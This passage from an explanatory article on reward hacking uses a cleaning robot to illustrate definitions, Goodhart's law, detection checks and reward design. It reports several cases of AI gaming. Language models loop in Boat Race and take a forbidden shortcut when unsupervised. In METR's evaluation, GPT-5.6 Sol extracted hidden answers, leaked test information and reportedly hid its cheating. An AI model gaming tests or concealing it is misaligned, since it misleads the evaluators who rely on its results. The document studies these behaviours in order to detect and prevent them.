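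In the paper's example, a robot chooses which of three rooms to clean. The owner values the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen at 1 each. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, although it ignores the kitchen. A proxy that rewards cleaning only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms. In this setting, a designer can safely leave out details if together they matter no more than the least important detail that stays in.

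This robot chooses rooms deterministically, and the result changes if it can also act at random. Suppose the room has 95 cells, the closet has 5, and the owner cares about the closet more than its size suggests. One coverage score counts the cells covered. The other, which matches what the owner wants, gives up to 60 points for the room and up to 40 for the closet, in proportion to the share of each covered.

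| Programme | Cells covered | Owner's score |
|---|---|---|
| Stays in its dock | 0 | 0 |
| Cleans the closet | 5 | 40 |
| Cleans the room | 95 | 60 |
| Cleans both | 100 | 100 |
| Cleans both, but stays in its dock one night in ten | 90 | 90 |

If the robot has only the first four programmes, both scores rank them in the same order and the pair is unhackable. Adding the last programme makes the pair hackable, because that programme covers fewer cells on average than cleaning the room alone (90 against 95) but has a higher owner's score (90 against 60).

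The same trick works on almost any pair of scores. On a scale from doing nothing to doing everything, cleaning the room stands at 95 under one score and 60 under the other. Any random mixture of "both" and "nothing" that lands between 60 and 95 therefore ranks below cleaning the room under the first score and above it under the second. The paper proves more generally that, over all stochastic policies (those that may act at random), two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. (The abstract mentions only the constant case.) The proof relies on return being a weighted sum of how often the agent takes each action in each state.

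Excluding policies with a low proxy return, or policies that act mostly at random, doesn't help because the remaining set still contains small variations in every direction. But if the policies are limited to a finite list and do not all behave alike, then for any goal there is an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the goal. The deterministic policies of a finite environment form such a list. The designer's own proxy may still not be the safe one. For example, a deterministic robot that covers 50 cells of the room has higher coverage than one that cleans the closet, but a lower score for its owner, about 32 against 40.

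The researchers concede that their definition is strict, arguably too strict, and that a hackable pair need not lead to hacking. For example, the pair in the table is hackable, but a robot that maximises the number of covered cells will clean everything, which is also the best outcome for the owner.

### A definition with a reference policy

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, start from how designers choose a proxy. They argue that a designer imagines some ordinary behaviour and picks a number that goes along with the goal under that behaviour. Their definition therefore needs a reference policy, which they call the base policy. A reward counts as a proxy only if it is positively correlated with the true reward over the states and actions that the reference policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when a policy π optimised for the proxy does worse on the true reward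 R than the reference policy:

J(π, R) < J(π_ref, R)

The correlation requirement excludes rewards that were never reasonable, such as the true reward with its sign reversed. The inequality means that a mediocre result does not count as hacking if it is still better than the reference.

An ordinary sweep, up and down the room in parallel lines, is the natural baseline for a cleaning robot. Suppose the goal is to cover new floor, but the proxy reward is 1 each time the robot enters a cell, even one it has already visited. The table compares 100 steps of sweeping with 100 steps of moving back and forth between two cells.

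| Kind of step | Proxy reward | New floor | Steps in the sweep | Steps when rocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enters a new cell | 1 | 1 | 80 | 1 |
| Turns on the spot | 0 | 0 | 15 | 0 |
| Re-enters a covered cell | 1 | 0 | 5 | 99 |
| Total proxy reward | | | 85 | 100 |
| Total new floor | | | 80 | 1 |

During the sweep, the correlation between the two rewards is 0.84, so the proxy looks good. They disagree only when the robot re-enters a covered cell, which happens on 5 steps in 100. An agent that maximises the proxy can spend its time re-entering covered cells. The correlation was measured on the sweep, and optimisation moves the agent to states that the sweep rarely visits. This is also the reason to penalise an agent for straying from a reference policy, a remedy the next section covers.

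Laidlaw and colleagues tested the definition in five simulated tasks. In all five, the proxy was correlated with the true reward under the reference policy, but training on the proxy alone produced a lower true reward than the reference policy did. In a version of Tomato Watering, the reference policy had a true reward of 5.86, compared with 2.35 for the agent trained on the proxy and 8.54 for an agent trained on the true reward.

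*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as less strict than the earlier one. In the example of the room and the closet, counting cells is hackable under the earlier definition, but a perfect optimiser of that count would do no worse than a sweep. The drawback is that whether a model counts as hacking the reward depends on the reference policy. The language models that learned to rock back and forth in Boat Race had drifted backwards before training, so learning to rock raised their hidden reward to about zero. They hacked the reward if the reference is a boat that sails laps, but not if it is the untrained models.

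### Goodhart's law as geometry

Goodhart's law is often stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, study one form of it, in which training on a proxy first improves the true reward and then reduces it.

A policy can be described by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted. These frequencies are the coordinates of a point, and the points for all possible policies fill a solid with flat faces. A reward function is a direction in this space, and a policy's return depends on how far its point lies in that direction. Training on the proxy moves the point along the proxy's direction. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90 degrees, the true reward rises too.

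Eventually the point reaches a face of the solid, which represents a limit on what any policy can do. Early in training, a cleaning robot can raise both its score and its real coverage by idling less. Once it no longer idles, it can raise the score only by taking time from something else, perhaps trips to the closet. The point then slides along the face in whatever direction still raises the proxy, which may lead away from the goal.

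Suppose the angle between the proxy and the true reward is 60 degrees, and the face turns the path by 50 degrees. In two dimensions, the path can turn in either of two directions.

| Direction of travel | Change in proxy per unit moved | Change in true reward per unit moved |
|---|---|---|
| Straight along the proxy | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Along a face that turns away from the true reward | 0.64 | −0.34 |
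| Along a face that turns towards the true reward | 0.64 | 0.98 |

The proxy rises equally fast along either face, so someone who sees only the proxy cannot tell whether the true reward is rising or falling. This leads to a cautious stopping rule. Let θ be the largest angle that the designer believes possible between the proxy and the true reward. Training should stop as soon as

(rise in proxy return) / (distance moved) < sin θ × (steepest possible rise)

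With θ at 60 degrees, sin θ is 0.87. Both faces in the table give 0.64, so training stops at the corner. If the face turned away from the true reward, the rule has prevented a loss, and if it turned towards it, the rule has given up a gain. (The paper's pseudocode prints the inequality the wrong way round, but its theorem has it as here.)

Karwowski and colleagues tried this in small artificial environments, including grids of up to 14 by 14 cells. They drew a true reward at random and blended it with a second random reward to make proxies of varying quality. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of the experiments. That share depends on how they generated the rewards, so it is a poor guide to how often a designer's own score will fail. The stopping rule prevented the fall every time, but it lost 10 to 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the environment. It also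 needs a trustworthy value for θ, because it may give no protection if the true angle is larger than the value used.

### Experiments with weaker and stronger agents

The geometry explains why more training can hurt. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested the effects of more training and other forms of stronger optimisation in four simulations: road traffic, an epidemic, insulin treatment for diabetes and the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine flawed proxies of three types, and each type has a counterpart in coverage.

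- A misweighted proxy contains the right elements in the wrong proportions, like a step cost that is too high.
- An ontological error replaces the goal with a different quantity, like counting cells a robot has passed over instead of cells it has cleaned.
- An error of scope measures the right thing in too small an area. A city that monitors speed only on highways may push its congestion onto local streets.

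The researchers trained networks of different sizes, the largest having between a hundred and ten thousand times as many parameters as the smallest, depending on the environment. For five of the nine proxies, larger networks ended with less true reward, and in four of those cases the drop was sudden. In one traffic simulation, the program controlled some of the cars joining a highway. The goal was a short average journey time, but the proxy was average speed. Smaller networks learned to merge while slowing the other traffic slightly. Above a certain size, the networks stopped their cars on the ramp. This raised the average speed because the many cars already on the highway moved faster, but the cars on the ramp stayed still. The change would have been hard to predict from the results for smaller networks.

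Kinds of strength other than size also mattered. In Riverraid, longer training on a proxy that gave too little weight to smooth movement first raised the true reward and then lowered it. Letting cars choose their acceleration more finely left the proxy reward about the same but reduced the true reward. More testing for infection, which gave the epidemic program better information, also slightly reduced the true reward.

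These findings don't show that stronger agents always game more. Four proxies caused no such drop. One rewarded the plane in Riverraid for staying alive while shooting as little as possible, and larger networks both survived longer and scored more points. Whether the insulin case counts as misaligned depends on what one takes as the goal. Pan and colleagues treated health risk as the proxy and the cost of treatment as the true reward, so a larger network that kept a patient healthier with more insulin counted as misaligned. Laidlaw and colleagues later reversed these roles in the same kind of simulation.

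Pan and colleagues also found that proxy and true reward usually stayed positively correlated across repeated runs of a trained policy, even when it was gaming the proxy. Only one of the setups showed a negative correlation. For example, suppose a robot skips the closet every night. On nights when its battery fails early, its score and the owner's satisfaction both fall, so the two are positively correlated even though the robot never cleans the closet.

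More recently, Çağatan and Zhao found no clear effect of size among the language models they trained on the gridworlds. Models of every size learned the back-and-forth trick in Boat Race. In Absent Supervisor, where an unsupervised agent can take a forbidden shortcut, two of the three runs with the 7-billion-parameter model reached about 25 in observed reward and 10 in hidden reward. The 14-billion model reached about 40 and 25. On these rounded figures the gap is 15 for both models, although the researchers say it narrowed. Four much larger models that had no training on the task had gaps of 13.5 to 17.1. If each unsupervised shortcut carries the same hidden penalty, all these models took it about equally often, and the larger trained model was better at the rest of the task. The trained models cover a narrow range of sizes, and the 14-billion runs stopped before training had fully converged.

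### When the scoring rule decides the result

When highly capable models game a test, it can be hard to tell how capable they are. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release in June. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a person needs for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* describes the test as more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

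METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. In another, its intermediate submissions contained code that revealed information about the hidden tests. Buntz (2026) gives METR's three estimates in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*.

| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon |
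|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours (confidence interval 13 to 11,400) |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours |

The highest estimate is over 20 times the lowest, for the same model and the same runs. METR does not consider any of them a robust measurement. The longest tasks take a person about a day, so an estimate of 270 hours is far longer than any task in the test. Discarding the runs removes data on several of the longest tasks, which are the most informative about a strong model.

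An evaluator scoring coverage faces the same choice on a smaller scale when a robot's map wrongly marks free cells as obstacles. The evaluator must either count those cells as missed or drop them from the total.

METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. This fits the idea that stronger models find more exploits, but it isn't a controlled test of that idea. METR notes that the prompts in its software may also affect how often models cheat. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that the model also tried to hide its cheating. If models can hide cheating, a low detected rate is weaker evidence of honest work.

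### Plotting the proxy against a second measure

The most direct check is to measure the intended goal separately at regular points in training and plot it beside the proxy. For a cleaning robot, the separate measure could be the floor area it sweeps, as recorded by an overhead camera. This measure must not contribute to the agent's reward, or it becomes part of the proxy.

The two numbers may have different scales. In 50 steps of Boat Race, perfect laps earn 25 in observed reward and 50 in hidden reward, so subtracting one from the other makes no sense. It helps to divide each by what a reference policy achieves:

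gap = (agent's proxy / reference's proxy) − (agent's goal / reference's goal)

With the sweep as reference, the gap is 100/85 − 1/80, or about 1.16, for the robot that rocks between two cells, and zero for the sweep itself. A gap that widens while the proxy rises is a sign of gaming. If both terms are low, the agent has probably just failed to learn.

This check can catch any kind of exploit, as long as the second measure does not share the flaw. A camera that cannot see into the closet, for example, will not show that the robot skipped it. A plot can also miss a sudden change if the measurements are too far apart, and a good result for one size of network does not guarantee a good result for a larger one. This check has the most evidence behind it, because Pan, Laidlaw, Çağatan and their colleagues all used some form of it to find gaming. But they worked in simulators, where the true reward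 is easy to compute. A robot's owner may be able to inspect its work only occasionally.

### Looking at where the agent went

A log of the agent's positions can reveal loops without any measure of the goal. A simple check is to count the different cells visited in the last 20 steps. The count is close to 20 for a sweep through open floor and 2 for a robot moving back and forth between two cells. Çağatan and Zhao plotted the cells that GPT-5-mini visited in one episode of Boat Race, and the plot clearly showed the agent collapsing into a two-cell loop.

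Counting cells misses wide loops, like the circles that the bicycle agent rode around its starting point. It also raises false alarms when a robot has to back out of a dead end. A more exact test is to find each time the robot returns to the same position with the same coverage map, and add up the reward it earned in between. If the total is above zero, the robot can keep gaining reward by repeating the loop, whatever its length. The log has to include everything else that affects the reward, such as how long a target takes to reappear. Çağatan and Zhao used their plot to illustrate a loop they had found, and did not measure how often such a test would miss a loop or raise a false alarm.

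A report of coverage by region will reveal a skipped closet that a loop test will miss. It would show 100 per cent for the room and 0 for the closet. Over many runs, the evaluator can also count how often the robot missed each cell, to distinguish a robot that misses different cells each night from one that always skips the closet.

The list of regions should come from a fixed floor plan, since the report would otherwise omit any region that the robot marked as an obstacle or never discovered. Regional figures can still hide thin uncut strips, because a mower that leaves them everywhere may have 95 per cent coverage in every region. The time taken to cover the last few per cent and the share of runs that never do so can help reveal these strips. Jonnarth and colleagues reported T90 and T99, the times taken to reach 90 and 99 per cent coverage, to compare the speed of their methods. Their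 results show that the last part can be slow, but they did not test whether these times detect gaming.

The same records can reveal an agent that seeks out noise. Bhaskara and Wang's curious agent moved from cell to cell among the random patterns, so a test for short loops might have missed the problem, but the share of time the agent spent in each half of the grid revealed it.

### Measuring again with a different grid or sensor

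An agent that exploits a detail of the measurement should lose much of its score when that detail changes. The robot that drives along the lines between rows in a 10-by-10-metre room scores 100 per cent on the original grid of 1-metre cells, because it touches every cell. If the evaluator shifts the grid sideways by half a metre, the robot's five passes touch cells that make up only half of the floor area. With 10-centimetre cells, the score drops to 20 per cent, close to the 15 per cent of the floor that the robot actually swept. A complete sweep scores 100 per cent on all three grids.

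Changing the grid does nothing about errors that arise before the grid is applied. If the robot's estimate of its position drifts, every grid drawn from that estimate will contain the same false coverage, and only an outside sensor can correct it. A new grid also won't reveal a loop or a closet that the robot skips.

Re-measurement has good experimental support from work outside coverage. Kadian and colleagues turned off sliding along walls, which exposed agents that relied on it. The scores of agents trained without sliding also fell, though by less, so an evaluator has to compare an agent's drop in score with that of an agent known to behave well. Flageat and Cully used the same principle when they ran each stored robot controller extra times, which exposed scores that came from luck.

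### Comparing the agent with a simple sweep

A designer who has no second measure may still have a policy they trust, such as a plain sweep for coverage. Pan and colleagues tested whether a program can spot gaming by measuring how far an agent's choices differ from those of a trusted policy. They used a small or medium-sized network as the trusted policy, and one of the researchers labelled other networks as acceptable or problematic based on their true rewards. At regular steps of a run, the detector compared the probabilities the two policies gave to each action.

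The table shows results for the Hellinger distance, one measure of difference. Each figure is the chance that a randomly chosen problematic policy gets a higher warning score than a randomly chosen acceptable one, so guessing would give 50 per cent.

| Task and flaw in the proxy | Average distance over the run | Range of distances over the run |
|---|---|---|
| Merging traffic, wrong weights | 81.0% | 76.2% |
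| Merging traffic, speed measured in one place | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merging traffic, speed instead of journey time | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Traffic bottleneck, wrong weights | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| Epidemic, political cost left out | 59.5% | 88.1% |

Every detector tested did poorly on at least one task, and a designer would not know in advance which detector to use. The samples were also small. The epidemic task had six problematic and seven acceptable policies, which makes 42 pairs, so one pair changes the result by more than two percentage points.

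Comparing actions can also miss large differences in outcome. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that in the insulin simulation, a small difference in each dose can add up to blood sugar levels far outside the healthy range. Similarly, a robot may act exactly like the sweep except in one of 95 cells, at the closet door, where it drives on instead of turning in. It then never visits the closet. Comparing how often the two robots visit each cell makes the difference obvious.

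The comparison is just as likely to raise a false alarm. A learned robot that finds a quicker route than the sweep will differ from it in many places without gaming anything. A large difference is therefore a reason to look at the run, but only checking the floor can show whether the robot gamed the metric. Pan and colleagues also warn against feeding a detector's output back into training without making the detector robust, because the agent will learn to evade it too.

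## Designing a score that is harder to game

The checks described so far find gaming after an agent has learned it. A designer can also prevent much of it by choosing the score with known exploits in mind. In the example with a room of 95 cells and a closet of 5, a full sweep takes 120 steps: 95 in the room, 20 across covered floor and 5 in the closet. The table compares a robot that completes this sweep with one that stops after the room and one that goes back and forth between two cells of the room.

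| Behaviour | Steps | Visits to any cell | Share of cells visited at least once | Worst-covered region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweeps the room and the closet | 120 | 120 | 100% | 100% |
| Sweeps the room and stops | 95 | 95 | 95% | 0% |
| Rocks between two cells | 120 | 120 | 2% | 0% |

Counting visits gives the full sweep and the rocking robot the same score, and ranks the robot that cleaned the whole room except the closet below both. Counting first visits ranks the three correctly, but missing the closet lowers the score by only 5 points. Scoring the worst-covered region penalizes skipping the closet more heavily, but doesn't distinguish a robot that cleaned the rest of the room from one that hardly moved. A designer therefore needs both the first-visit count and the worst-region score, and their accuracy depends on several other choices.

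### What to reward

Rewarding an agent only the first time it covers a cell stops it from collecting more reward by going back and forth. But the agent then needs a coverage map as part of its input, and it gets no reward while crossing floor it has already covered.

The rule also suits only jobs that don't need repeating. Dust settles again, and a patrol robot has to return to places it has already checked. A designer can let a cell give a reward again after a waiting period, but a short period lets the robot loop again. If cells give a reward again after 10 steps, a robot can circle the same ten cells and earn 1 at every step with a coverage ratio of 10 per cent. The waiting period should be at least as long as the robot takes to cover the whole floor.

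The designer can guide the agent across covered floor by adding a reward equal to the change in a potential, which gives no net reward for a loop. Suppose the potential is −b times the distance to the nearest uncovered cell. Without discounting, each of the 20 steps towards the closet then earns b, and each step back loses b.

This guidance can penalize the robot for finishing the room. When it enters the last uncovered cell there, the distance to the nearest uncovered cell jumps from 1 step to 21, so the potential falls by 20b. The step earns 1 for the new cell and loses 20b, for a net reward of −1 if b is 0.1. The robot gets the 20b back on the way to the closet, and the best policy is still the full sweep. But a learner that has not yet found the closet gets only a loss for finishing the room. Keeping b below 0.05 avoids this net loss but weakens the signal along the way.

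### What to measure

The denominator of the coverage ratio should be the area the robot can reach, calculated before the run from an up-to-date floor plan. The robot then can't raise its ratio by leaving a room undiscovered or by marking free floor as an obstacle. But if somebody shuts the door to a closet that makes up 5 per cent of that area, the robot can cover at most 95 per cent, and with a target of 99 per cent it will search until its time runs out. Someone can remove the closet from the denominator for that run, but if the program does so whenever the robot reports a closed door, the robot can raise its ratio by reporting open doors as closed.

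The definition of "reachable" also has to account for the robot's shape. A round robot with a radius of 15 centimetres can't touch the last 48 square centimetres of a square corner, or about three and a half cells on the 3.75-centimetre grid that Jonnarth and colleagues used. These cells don't affect a first-visit reward, since no policy can earn them, but they make a target of exactly 100 per cent impossible to meet.

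The numerator should come from a sensor or map that the agent can't influence. This is easy in a simulator, because the program tracks the robot's true position. A home or factory needs extra equipment, such as an overhead camera. A common compromise is to train in simulation on the true position and have the real robot use its own estimate of its position. That keeps errors in the estimate out of the training reward, but it doesn't make the robot's own coverage report accurate.

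Cells should be small, and the program should move the grid by a random amount at the start of each episode. If a cell counts as soon as the brush touches it, an isolated pass over a randomly placed grid gets credit on average for a strip as wide as

brush width + cell width

A pass of the brush touches every cell whose centre lies within a strip as wide as the brush plus one cell. With a 30-centimetre brush and 1-metre cells, that strip is 1.3 metres wide. The robot that drove five passes along the lines between rows, 2 metres apart, scored 100 per cent on the fixed grid. On a randomly placed grid, it averages about 1.3 / 2 = 65 per cent. Moving the grid removes the benefit of lining up with it, but the score is still far above the 15 per cent of the floor that the robot sweeps. With 10-centimetre cells, the average falls to 20 per cent. Shrinking the cells therefore lowers the score more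 than moving the grid does, but it needs more memory. Moving the grid has little drawback apart from some random variation in the score of any given route.

### What to report

The score of the worst-covered region is informative only if the regions are well chosen. Suppose the designer divides the floor into halves, so that the closet's 5 cells share a region with 45 cells of the room. A robot that skips the closet then has a worst-region score of 90 per cent instead of 0. Very small regions have the opposite problem, because a single missed cell can bring the score down to zero.

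Training on the worst region as well gives the learner little feedback, because the lowest figure stays at zero throughout the sweep of the room, while the closet is still untouched. A gentler version gives each region the same total reward, for example 50 points for the room and 50 for the closet. Each closet cell is then worth 10, and the 25-step trip is worthwhile at any step penalty below 2, compared with 0.2 before. Room cells, however, are now worth only about 0.53 each. Visiting a single missed cell 20 steps away in the room was worthwhile at step penalties up to 0.048, but the limit is now 0.025. With the new weights, the robot is less likely to skip the closet but more likely to leave scattered cells in the room.

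Designers should keep at least one measure of the job out of training. Leike and colleagues did this in their gridworlds with a hidden reward, which they call the performance function. They warn that each performance function is specific to its environment and may not carry over to other cases of the same problem, so a designer has to write a new one for every task.

Jonnarth and colleagues tested their robots on maps that were not used in training. This shows whether a policy works in unfamiliar surroundings, but it can't reveal a flaw in the score, because the new maps are scored the same way.

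Even a separate measure loses some of its value each time a designer uses it to make a choice. Suppose 20 trained robots are equally good and the evaluation has a random error of about 2 percentage points. The highest-scoring robot will appear, on average, about 3.7 points better than it is. If the designer keeps changing the reward until the evaluation score looks good, the evaluation score becomes a target too. Keeping one final inspection for the finished robot avoids this, but the inspection costs money.

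### When a repair causes the next failure

A designer who sees a robot rocking between two cells may penalise revisits, as Heydari and colleagues did with a penalty of 0.5. The table applies this penalty to the room and the closet, assuming that the robot can stop at any time. The final row adds a bonus for finishing.

| Reward | Full sweep | Skips the closet | Rocks for 120 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
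| 1 for every visit | 120 | 95 | 120 |
| 1 for first visits only | 100 | 95 | 2 |
| 1 for first visits, −0.5 for revisits | 90 | 95 | −57 |
| The same, plus 10 for complete coverage | 100 | 95 | −57 |

The penalty strongly discourages rocking, but crossing 20 covered cells now subtracts 10 from the score and the closet adds only 5, so the best policy is to skip the closet. First-visit rewards had already stopped rocking from raising the score, so the penalty was needed only to discourage overlap, and a smaller one would have done that without making the agent skip the closet. Visiting the closet raises the score as long as the penalty is below 5/20 = 0.25 per cell. For a single uncovered cell at the same distance, the limit is 1/20 = 0.05.

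A completion bonus makes finishing score higher than skipping the closet if it exceeds 5, or about 6.5 with a discount factor of 0.99. But the agent receives it only after finishing, so a learner that never reaches the closet can't learn from it. The finishing bonus that Jonnarth and colleagues tried had no effect, but their other rewards already favoured finishing, so the result doesn't show whether a bonus can correct a reward that favours skipping.

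Heydari and colleagues avoided the problem because their robot could not stop early. A robot that has to keep moving loses 0.5 for each step on covered floor wherever it goes, so it loses nothing extra by heading to the closet. But with their target of 90 per cent, the robot would never have needed to go there.

The total variation reward can go wrong in a similar way. If its weight is too large, the mower stands still, as Jonnarth and colleagues warn. The threshold depends on the lawn and on discounting. For a square lawn with 6-metre sides, the area reward adds up to about 920 over a complete job, and the incremental total variation term subtracts about 92 times the weight λ for the finished lawn's outline. Without discounting, standing still therefore scores higher than finishing the job only when λ is above about 10.

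Discounting makes the danger much greater, because the mower incurs most of the boundary penalty on its first track, while the reward for filling in the rest comes later. At a discount factor of 0.99, mowing in parallel tracks earns roughly 100 − 37λ more than standing still, so the advantage disappears at a λ of about 2.7. Jonnarth and colleagues used a λ of 1 for mowing, which is below that limit. For exploration, they found that a lower weight worked better and used 0.2.

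Penalties for side effects can also cause unwanted behaviour. An agent that has to move a box may break a vase on the way. One proposed remedy penalises the difference between the state of the world and what it would have been if the agent had done nothing. Leike and colleagues point out that this can lead an agent to finish its task and then restore the original state. A cleaning robot, for example, could learn to put the dirt back on the floor after cleaning it.

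### Island Navigation

A step cost is the most common addition to a coverage reward, but Çağatan and Zhao found a case where it rewarded language models for ending episodes badly. In the gridworld Island Navigation, the agent has to reach a goal without walking into the water. It loses 1 point per step and earns 50 at the goal, and the episode ends when it reaches either the goal or the water. The observed and hidden rewards are the same here, so the score reflects the task.

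The smaller trained models, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, headed for the water. After reading the runs, the researchers concluded that the models mistook water for the goal, probably because both end the episode. The scoring then favored this mistake because each step subtracts a point. A model that walks into the water after 3 steps scores −3, while one that wanders for all 50 steps scores −50. If a group of four runs scores −3, −8, −50 and −50, the average is about −28, and GRPO reinforces the two runs above it, which ended in the water.

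If one of the four had reached the goal, it would have scored about 46 and raised the average to near −4. The algorithm would then have strongly reinforced that run and barely reinforced the quickest drowning. One of the runs with the 14-billion-parameter model found the goal and ended near the maximum of about 45. The other runs at that size did not do so reliably, and the researchers are cautious about attributing the success to the model's size.

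Training may not have created the habit. Before training, the four models averaged between −2.1 and −7.6, well above the −50 that a model would have scored by wandering until time ran out, although Çağatan and Zhao describe these averages as near the floor. Most episodes were probably already ending after a few steps. If so, the step penalty mainly preserved an existing mistake.

These models failed to learn rather than gamed the metric, since they scored far below an agent that reaches the goal. Still, the designer's choice of reward made the failure more likely. One fix is to penalize a bad ending at least as much as the remaining steps would have been penalized. With a 50-point penalty for entering the water, drowning quickly scores −53 and is no longer better than wandering, though the models would still have to discover the goal.

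Coverage robots could face the same incentive. In Jonnarth and colleagues' training, the episode continued after a collision. If a collision had ended it, a stuck robot could have driven into a wall and lost 10 points instead of 100 in step penalties, before discounting.

### Keeping the agent close to a trusted policy

A designer can also keep the score unchanged and adjust the strength or direction of the optimisation during training. For example, penalising the agent for departing from a reference policy, such as an ordinary sweep, keeps it in situations where the score correlates with the goal.

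An action-based penalty compares the probabilities that the two policies give to each action in each state the agent reaches. An occupancy-based penalty compares the share of time the two policies spend taking each action in each state. Laidlaw and colleagues argue for the occupancy-based penalty, because a small difference in actions can lead an agent to very different states.

Their measure of the difference is the chi-squared divergence. Let p be the share of its time that the agent spends on a given state and action, and q the reference policy's share. Then

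χ² = Σ p²/q − 1

where the sum runs over all states and actions. It is zero when the two policies spend their time identically, and it grows quickly when the agent often does something that the reference rarely does. Training then maximises

proxy return − λ√χ², with λ = σ√(1 − r²)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the proxy reward and r is the correlation between the proxy and the true reward, both under the reference policy. The penalty shrinks as r increases.

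For example, in the previous section's sweep, where the proxy rewarded entering any cell, 80 per cent of steps entered new cells, 15 per cent were turns and 5 per cent were revisits. With a correlation of 0.84 and a spread of 0.36, λ is about 0.19. For simplicity, the table treats these three kinds of step as the only states. It also includes a tidier sweep, with shares of 90, 7 and 3 per cent.

| Behaviour | New floor per step | Proxy per step | Penalty | Proxy minus penalty |
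|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sweep (the reference) | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0 | 0.85 |
| Tidier sweep | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.05 | 0.88 |
| Rocking between two cells | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.16 |

Under the plain proxy, rocking comes first. With the penalty it comes last, and the tidier sweep, which really is better, comes first.

Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the true reward. With P for the proxy and R for the true reward,

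[J(π, R) − J(π_ref, R)] / σ_R ≥ (1/r) × { [J(π, P) − J(π_ref, P)] / σ_P − √((1 − r²)χ²) }

If the right-hand side is positive, the agent does better than the reference on the true reward. For the tidier sweep, the bound guarantees at least 0.04 more new floor per step, and the actual gain is 0.10. For the rocking robot, the right-hand side is negative, so the bound doesn't guarantee any improvement. The researchers prove that almost no action-based penalty can give a comparable guarantee.

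The bound does not apply to an agent that does something the reference policy never does, and this matters for coverage. If the trusted sweep never enters the closet, the bound guarantees nothing about an agent that does, and the penalty discourages the agent from entering.

The penalty is also much smaller when a robot leaves out part of the reference behavior than when it adds something new. Suppose the reference is the full 120-step sweep, and a robot copies the first 95 steps and then stops. The state includes the coverage map, so all 120 steps are different states. The robot spends 1/95 of its time in each of the first 95, where the reference spends 1/120, so χ² is 120/95 − 1 = 0.26, compared with 18.6 for the rocking robot. A designer who uses this penalty still needs to check separately that the robot covers the closet.

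### What the penalties achieved

Computing χ² exactly is rarely possible outside small examples. Laidlaw and colleagues estimated it by training a second network to distinguish the agent's states and actions from those of the reference policy. They alternated between updating this network and updating the agent. An action-based penalty is simpler because the program can calculate it directly from the two policies.

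The table gives the median true reward over five training runs. Both penalties use the chi-squared divergence, and the occupancy penalty compares states and actions together.

| Task | Reference policy | Proxy alone | Action penalty | Occupancy penalty | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Epidemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.29 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
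| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −74.8 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomato Watering | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.24 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Each penalty prevented the collapse caused by training on the proxy alone. The action penalty did not improve on the reference policy in the epidemic and insulin tasks, while the occupancy penalty improved on it in all four tasks. With the occupancy penalty, the improvement was about 85 per cent of that from training on the true reward in the traffic and insulin tasks, but only 11 per cent in the epidemic task. In Tomato Watering, the agent trained with the occupancy penalty outperformed the one trained on the true reward, so the latter had not found the best policy.

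In traffic, the occupancy penalty has only a small advantage over the action penalty, and that advantage depends on which version is used. A version that compared only states, not actions, ended at −2.18 thousand, hardly better than the reference. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, the usual choice for language models, penalises rare behaviour less steeply. Switching to it gave similar or somewhat worse results in most cases. The largest gap was in Tomato Watering, where the switch lowered the occupancy penalty's score from 9.17 to 6.86.

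All these figures use whichever penalty weight in a range gave the highest true reward. A designer who can't measure the true reward can't choose the weight that way. The formula for λ also requires some measurements of the true reward, to find the correlation r, but inspecting a small sample of ordinary sweeps might be enough for a rough estimate. In the researchers' tests, the occupancy penalties also worked well over a wider range of weights than the action penalties.

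The two kinds of penalty are equivalent for chatbots that give a single reply, so the experiment with a language model could not compare them. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the penalties to differ for models that hold longer conversations or use tools.

### Hard constraints

The designer can set a constraint, such as at least 90 per cent coverage in every region, and ask for the quickest route that meets it. This avoids having to decide how many steps a closet cell is worth. The robot then has to cover all 5 cells in the closet, because 90 per cent of 5 is 4.5, and 86 of the 95 cells in the room. A 90 per cent minimum for the whole floor would have allowed it to skip the closet.

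Limits are often easier to choose than weights, because an owner can say what would be unacceptable. But they can be impossible to meet. If the closet door is shut, no route satisfies the constraint, so the designer must decide in advance what the robot should do in that case. And if the limit is checked against the robot's own map, the robot can satisfy it with false coverage as easily as it could have earned a reward that way.

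Laidlaw and colleagues object that constraints only move the difficulty, since someone now has to specify the right constraints and weights instead of the right reward. Leike and colleagues make a similar point about safety, arguing that an explicit list of everything a robot must not do, such as scratching the furniture or bumping into people, is laborious, brittle and unlikely to scale. A per-region limit on coverage is less open to this criticism than such a list, because a floor plan has a known number of rooms.

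### Planners that guarantee coverage

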